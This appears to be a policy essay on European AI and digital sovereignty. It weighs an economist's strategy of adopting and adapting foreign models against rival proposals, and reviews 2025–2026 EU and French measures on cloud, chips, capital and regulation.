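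The conditions were also unusually good. France had experienced nuclear engineers from its abandoned programme and a state buyer with a long list of orders. The licence gave Framatome the designs, and Westinghouse could not switch off a finished reactor. By contrast, a European company that uses an American AI model over the internet cannot inspect the model and loses access if the supplier closes its account. An open-weight model is closer to a Westinghouse licence, since the user keeps a copy and can adapt it, but it rarely comes with the data and know-how needed to train the next one.

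South Korea's reactors also descend from American designs, and Westinghouse disputed the Korean companies' right to export them until a settlement in January 2025. Imported technology can therefore make a country fairly independent at home and still restrict what it sells abroad, which is a problem for a strategy based on exports. A country can also lose its independence over time. Vsquared Deep Brief points out that after France stopped ordering reactors, its experienced workers retired without successors. Its next reactor, at Flamanville, was connected to the grid in December 2024, twelve years late.

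### Cloud, chips and models

Colin has written little about the separate layers of AI, so most of what his strategy means for them is inference.

| Layer | What Colin has said | What seems to follow |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud | The cloud has reached saturation, as factories had by the 1970s. He appears to have proposed no policy on cloud providers. | Rent from the hyperscalers and spend scarce capital elsewhere. |
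| Chips | Semiconductors deserve strategic investment. He does not say which part of the industry. | Build on existing strengths such as ASML's machines, rather than copy Nvidia or TSMC. |
| Frontier models | Europe's task is not to invent the next breakthrough, and electrification matters more than new models. | Adapt other developers' models instead of paying for a European OpenAI. |

The inference about chips has support from Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, which wants EU policy to make Europe indispensable rather than self-sufficient by concentrating on products that foreign chipmakers cannot do without. Europe would still have to import AI chips. Gerut (2026), in *Getting control where we can*, quotes Mistral's technology chief, Timothée Lacroix, as saying that there is "no equivalent in Europe" to them.

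### Two rival answers

EuroStack is a campaign for European digital infrastructure, from chips and networks to cloud and AI. *EuroStack* (Bria, Timmers and Gernone, 2025), a report for the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, proposed spending about €300 billion over ten years. In March 2025 nearly a hundred companies and associations, including Airbus and OVHcloud, asked the European Commission for an infrastructure fund and for rules requiring public bodies to buy more European technology. Guaranteed orders would give European suppliers the income to invest and improve. *From Common Worries to Digital Commons* (2026), from the Dutch institute Clingendael, also calls for new procurement rules, and argues that the "sovereign clouds" of American providers ensure neither confidentiality nor continuity of service.

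EuroStack argues against Colin that nobody can build a secure industry on infrastructure that a foreign government can withdraw. The example of South Korea, Colin's own model country, strengthens this objection. As well as improving foreign products, South Korea built a state-owned steelworks after foreign lenders had judged the project uneconomic, and it kept Japanese cars out of its home market for decades. The French reactors also depended on a state customer that bought from domestic suppliers.

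Colin's best reply is export discipline. Korean companies received protection but had to sell abroad, whereas requiring ministries to buy from European suppliers guarantees customers to good and bad suppliers alike. Andromède, the French state's failed cloud, never faced such a test. The money is also a problem, because EuroStack's €300 billion over ten years is €30 billion a year across all layers, while *European Digital Sovereignty* put the cost of duplicating Europe's rented cloud capacity alone at about €50 billion a year. EuroStack could still be worth its price for the most sensitive uses, such as defence and health records.

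The economist Luis Garicano and his co-writers at the newsletter Silicon Continent take nearly the opposite view. They argue that Europe should let others pay for the race to build frontier models and adopt the results quickly, while ensuring that customers can switch providers. Competition between developers keeps prices down, so most of the benefit goes to those who use AI well. Colin agrees that Europe should improve on other people's inventions. But if adoption matters most, why force savers to finance semiconductor plants? Services make up about 70% of the EU's economy, and language models are better at legal and office work than at running a factory. In 2019 Colin assumed that productivity would grow mainly in software and export industries, while local services would provide jobs. AI makes that division look doubtful, which is a serious objection to his focus on manufacturing. The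 weakness of Silicon Continent's approach is that it depends on continued access to foreign models, which Washington can limit, as it did with two American models in June 2026.

### Does a specialised supplier have any power?

Toyota's parts makers could be very powerful. In February 1997 a fire destroyed the Aisin factory that made almost all of Toyota's brake valves, and Toyota had to stop nearly all its Japanese production for several days. A European AI supplier could become equally important to a carmaker. The supplier could then charge a good price, but it would have no leverage over the American companies that provide its model and computing power.

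DeepL, a translation company in Cologne, is the kind of specialist Colin describes. It trains its own models and had made European data protection a selling point. In April 2026 it told paying customers that it would start processing data on Amazon's cloud as well as its own servers. Tech Policy Press presents this as part of a wider pattern in which Europe's attempts to build AI deepen its dependence on three American clouds. DeepL can still use the competition between Amazon, Microsoft and Google to bargain over price, but it can do little about a decision in Washington that binds all three. Google and Microsoft also sell their own translation services.

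ASML is in a much stronger position, because no other company makes its most advanced machines. *Bolted to the Floor, Not Written in the Clouds*, from the American think tank ICLE, recommends that Europe seek leverage through mutual dependence and build serious computing capacity at home. ASML is the obvious example of such leverage. Yet the light source in its most advanced machines comes from San Diego, which helped Washington press for limits on their sale to China. Dubach (2026), in *Krugman, Fable 5, and Europe in Decline?*, also points out that Europe is strong in chipmaking machines but doesn't control most of the other layers of AI.

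A specialist therefore gains power over Americans only if Americans need its product. They would not need hundreds of AI suppliers that serve German and Italian factories. Those suppliers would make Europe more productive, but being cut off from American models would do more damage as more factories came to rely on them. Colin does not address this problem in the essay, and it is probably the largest gap in his plan.

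Small models could partly protect his suppliers. Finding a faulty weld does not take a frontier model. A small one, running on chips the factory already owns, can do it and will keep working if an American company closes an account. Dubach is right that chips and updates would remain hard to replace during a long cut-off, but a supplier that can fall back on such a model has time to look for another source, and its American provider has less power over it.

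## 2025 and 2026: French and EU plans compared with Colin's view

European governments want to build much of what Colin would leave to others. They agree with him that Europe lacks capital and relies on American technology, but the American restrictions of June 2026 convinced many of them that Europe also needs its own frontier models.

### From the Paris summit to the June package

Emmanuel Macron hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, just as Colin's essay appeared in French. Macron announced €109 billion of planned AI investment in France, mostly for data centres. Much of the money was due to come from the United Arab Emirates and the Canadian investor Brookfield. The investment would put more computers in France, but foreigners would own many of them and American companies would design the chips. European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen announced InvestAI,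 a plan to mobilise €200 billion, including €20 billion for "gigafactories", very large data centres for training AI models.

In November 2025, France and Germany held a summit in Berlin on digital sovereignty, an idea Germany had long been wary of. *Toward European Digital Sovereignty* (Chimits, Lebaudy and Vauchelle, 2026) describes the meeting as the first at which both governments explicitly agreed to protect European data from foreign laws.

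The Commission presented its Technological Sovereignty Package on 3 June 2026, after several delays. The package contains two proposed laws and two strategies:

- The Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA) would grade cloud services for public bodies, speed up the building of data centres and support European AI research, including work on frontier models.
- The Chips Act 2.0 would connect European chipmakers with industrial customers and let the Commission order manufacturers to give priority to certain chips in a shortage.
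- The Open Source Strategy promotes software whose code anyone can inspect and modify, with a target of €2 billion over seven years.
- The energy roadmap covers digital technology and AI in the energy system.

The strategies are not binding, and both the European Parliament and the member states must approve the laws. Members of the Parliament set out what they wanted from CADA on 11 November, according to Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026). CADA was still a proposal a week later, when the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) noted that several European organisations supported it, while critics, most of them non-European, considered it discriminatory.

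Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president in charge of technological sovereignty, said at the launch that Europe was "adopting faster than developing" and that this had to change (*Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen and Commissioner Jørgensen*). Colin thinks nearly the opposite, that Europe should get better at adopting and improving what others have developed.

### The American restrictions of June 2026

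The following week, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its most advanced models, Fable and Mythos. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Europe frets over American AI as the tech world descends on France* that Anthropic switched the models off for everyone because it found it impractical to separate foreigners from Americans on a shared cloud. European customers lost access even though the order was not about any dispute with them.

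The suspension had evidently ended by November 2026, when Anthropic announced in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 was generally available and that cybersecurity and biomedical research organisations could apply for Mythos 5.2.

Even so, the episode greatly strengthened the official case for sovereignty. Microsoft had denied cutting off services to the International Criminal Court, but this time nobody could dispute that the service had stopped. Storing data in Frankfurt would not have helped, nor would a good relationship with Anthropic, which did not want to lose its customers.

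The order covered only one developer, so Europeans could still use models from OpenAI and Google. A company that could switch quickly probably lost little. But the best alternatives were also American, and a broader order could have blocked access to them too.

CADA's cloud rules would not have prevented any of this, because they concern the cloud services that public bodies buy, while Anthropic sells its models to everyone. A European customer would have needed a comparable European model, or an open-weight one already running on its own machines. This may explain why governments talked more about models in the following months.

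### From VivaTech to the Paris call

France and Germany called for European sovereignty in AI on 17 June at the VivaTech trade fair in Paris. Euronews' *France and Germany call for European AI sovereignty at VivaTech* (2026) presented the call as a response to the suspension. Stanciuc noted that Mistral had become the company most often cited as Europe's answer, although critics outside France doubted that one national champion was enough.

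France and the Netherlands followed with a joint statement in September. In the text published by the Dutch government, they say they want to "double down" on developing frontier models and securing access to them. They also ask for European content criteria in public procurement and strong protection of sensitive cloud data against foreign laws. The Dutch position had changed considerably since 2022, when the Netherlands opposed ownership rules for cloud providers.

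Parts of the statement are close to Colin's thinking. It points to Europe's strengths in lithography machines and in AI embedded in products. It also suggests encouraging technology transfers, an idea similar to the joint ventures with Chinese manufacturers that Colin has discussed.

On 2 December, political and business leaders met in Paris and the French presidency published a call for European technological and industrial leadership. Airbus, ASML, BMW, Ericsson, Mistral, Nokia, SAP and Siemens backed joint projects. BMW, Mistral and Siemens will develop AI models for designing and testing vehicles, and ASML and Mistral will build computing capacity, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*. The French presidency, which is promoting the eight companies' projects, estimated that they could add up to €150 billion a year to European GDP by 2030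 to 2035, less than 1% of the EU's economy.

The vehicle project is probably the closest official policy comes to Colin's idea of AI suppliers within industrial supply chains. But Colin expected new, specialised companies to do this work, whereas the summit brought together some of Europe's largest companies.

The same day, Germany, Finland, France, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Lab (EFAI), a non-profit that will work on frontier models. In *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026), the French presidency called it a historic initiative for "sovereign" AI research. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports initial funding of over €1 billion and a start in the second quarter of 2027. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) reports €800 million of private pledges over five years, plus computing time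 from governments. The computing time may account for the difference.

Two days earlier, an EU envoy had said that Europe had 12 to 18 months to catch up with the United States and China, according to Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026). About a third of that time will have passed before EFAI opens. The private pledges come to €160 million a year, which can pay for good research but not for a rival to the largest American laboratories. Colin appears to have said nothing about EFAI. He would probably object to its goal, but a laboratory that published open-weight models could be very useful to the suppliers he has in mind.

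### Compute

The Commission argues that Europe has too few data centres, which forces companies to run important work on foreign hyperscalers' infrastructure. It wants to triple capacity within five to seven years. Member states would create zones where data centres get permits within 12 months, and could share spare capacity through a "EuroCloud Federation". The Commission estimates that data centres need €200 billion by 2036, and cloud, AI and gigafactories another €100 billion. Open Future's *European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026) points out that these sums are mostly targets for raising money. Public funds would be used to attract private investors.

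The tripling would start from a low base. *Europe 2031* estimated that Europe had 1.4 gigawatts of AI computing capacity in January 2025, when the United States had about four times as much. If Europe's AI capacity tripled along with its data centres, it would reach 4.2 gigawatts, still less than the United States had in January 2025. More data centres would make Europe less dependent on American facilities, but would not put it level with the United States.

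The chips would still come mainly from American designers. The first Chips Act, in 2023, aimed to double Europe's share of world production to 20% by 2030 with about €52 billion of public and private investment. The share remains below 10%, according to *EU Unveils Sweeping Tech Sovereignty Push, Balancing Autonomy with Openness* (Jahangir, 2026). The Commission now estimates that the industry needs another €120 billion, and has shifted its attention from subsidising factories to finding customers for them. Chip projects would also get permits within 12 months, according to *EU Proposes Tech Sovereignty Package with Major Implications for Digital Markets* (Jones Day, 2026).

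Colin agrees that leadership in AI depends largely on money and chips, and he names semiconductors as an industry worth supporting. The new focus on customers also fits his argument about parts makers. But he considers electrifying the economy more important than building new models, and the two goals may conflict. Data centres already use about 2.5% of the EU's electricity, and Jahangir reports the Commission's own warning that their uncontrolled growth could strain the grid and raise prices. Factories switching from gas to electricity would then pay more for power or wait longer for a connection.

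The energy roadmap is closer to Colin's hunch about the programmable grid, because the Commission at least treats energy and digital technology as one problem. The Commission estimates that energy investment falls short by €400 billion a year, far more than it wants to spend on data centres.

### Cloud

The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) says that European providers' share of their home market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has not recovered. EUISS gives a lower starting figure of 22% but agrees on the current share. The Commission worries that foreign governments could demand data or interrupt services.

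Its main remedy is a four-level scale, described in *Europe Means Business on Cloud and AI Sovereignty* by RUSI, a London defence think tank.

| Level | Main requirement |
|---|---|
| 1 | The provider keeps data in Europe. |
| 2 | Auditors check the provider, which must limit the effects of foreign control. |
| 3 | No foreign control, and staff must meet EU requirements. |
| 4 | Europeans develop and control the whole service. |

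All public bodies would have to use at least level 1, and each member state would decide which of its services need more. The Commission expects only about 1% of public services to need level 4. It could approve foreign countries, whose providers could then qualify up to level 3. If it approved the United States, Amazon or Microsoft could compete for nearly all public contracts. The cloud rules have no separate budget, and public bodies would pay any extra cost of a European service.

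The CADA proposal is much more modest than the language around it. Electron Libre's *72 mentions of “sovereignty,” zero definitions* counted the uses of "sovereign" and "sovereignty" in the proposal, which defines neither. Colin appears to have said nothing about CADA, but in practice it is fairly compatible with his approach, because Europe would pay for independence where a failure would be most dangerous and go on renting the rest. EuroStack's supporters have more reason than Colin to be disappointed.

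RUSI objects, as Colin could easily have done, that European providers with guaranteed government customers may never become competitive, even if they grow large. CADA has no equivalent of South Korea's export discipline. CADA's supporters can reply that the United States also controls which clouds its government uses, and that a hospital needs a reliable service whether or not the provider exports.

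Governments may not follow their own advice either. France's domestic intelligence agency extended its contract with the American company Palantir in December 2025, while French ministers were promoting European alternatives. The Commission designed the higher levels for customers such as intelligence agencies.

### Capital markets

The official diagnosis on capital is nearly the same as Colin's. The Commission says Europe lacks the risk capital to turn promising companies into large ones. Its broadest remedy is the Savings and Investments Union, launched in March 2025. The plan would encourage households to move money from bank deposits into shares and funds, and make it easier to invest across borders. It consists mainly of legal changes and has no large budget of its own. France and the Netherlands called for it to be completed in their September statement.

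Colin's financial repression would compel savers to invest in Europe, whereas the Commission wants to make European investments more attractive and leave savers free to choose. The Commission's plan is more acceptable politically, and it addresses fragmentation more directly by making it easier for an investor in Munich to buy shares in a Portuguese company. But savers may still prefer American shares if these earn more.

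The Scaleup Europe Fund is a more direct attempt to supply capital. The Commission completed the legal steps to create it on 4 August 2026, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Legal steps completed to set up Scaleup Europe Fund* (2026). The private equity firm EQT manages the fund, whose first deal was to co-lead a €1 billion funding round for the satellite company ICEYE. The often-reported €5 billion is a target, and the final amount could be higher or lower, according to Capital Riesgo's *EQT selected to lead the Scaleup Europe Fund*.

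The Commission has promised €1 billion, according to the European Innovation Council's *Scaleup Europe Fund*. Didymus (2026) reported in *EIFO anchors EQT-managed European scaleup fund with €200m commitment* that Denmark's state investment fund EIFO has added €200 million. The Dutch pension fund ABP has added €250 million, bringing these three commitments to €1.45 billion, or 29% of the target. Other founding investors include Allianz and Novo Holdings, but none is French. That fits the view that pension systems matter more than rich families, since ABP invests the kind of pension savings that France largely lacks.

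If the fund reaches its €5 billion target, it would cover about half of OpenAI's adjusted operating loss for the third quarter of 2026, or about 46 days of losses. That loss was reportedly $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (November 2026), and €5 billion is $5.4 billion at about $1.08 to the euro, the rate Hürriyet Daily News used. Neither Colin nor the Commission has made this comparison.

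The fund could not pay for a European OpenAI, which supports Colin's advice to stay out of that race. But comparing it with OpenAI's loss is unfair to the fund. That loss includes the cost of serving OpenAI's many users as well as developing models. The fund will buy shares that may gain value, and it can bring in other investors, as it did with ICEYE. It was also meant to support more than one company. It could invest €100 million in each of fifty companies, and many of Colin's specialised suppliers would need less than that.

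The Commission is working on a larger fund, the Sovereign Tech Equity Fund, which Gupta (2026) puts at €50 billion in *Why the EU's €50bn bet on AI and quantum*. Gupta argues that the EU tends to meet its targets when it buys something itself or guarantees a market, and to miss them when it depends on private money, as this fund would. If that is right, Colin has some reason to prefer steering savings by law, and the June package may also miss its targets, because most of its money is supposed to come from private investors.

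### Regulation

Governments increasingly agree that Europe regulates too much, a diagnosis Colin rejects. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments to the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. According to Niestadt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), it was meant to solve practical problems and lighten the burden on companies. France and Germany had supported pausing some obligations for high-risk uses. The member states gave the simpler rules final approval in June 2026 (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). Unlike the other remedies, simplifying the rules needs almost no public money.

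Colin would probably expect little from lighter AI rules, since a French startup would still need German-speaking salespeople to sell in Germany. The proposed "28th regime" should appeal to him more, because it would let an innovative company choose one European set of rules instead of 27 national ones. Chimits and colleagues reported in January 2026 that member states were still resisting the idea.

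CADA could even add to fragmentation. It would improve on the competing national definitions of a sovereign cloud by replacing them with one European scale, but each government would decide which services need which level. Polish hospitals might require level 2, for example, while French ones require level 3. Small European providers would find it harder to meet these different demands than the hyperscalers would.

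Rules for American companies also risk a political backlash in the United States, which Colin seems to have underestimated. On 16 December 2025, the Trump administration publicly named Mistral, SAP, Spotify and other European companies as possible targets of trade retaliation, according to Chimits and colleagues. European companies may therefore suffer in the American market because of their governments' digital policies, even if American customers have nothing against them.
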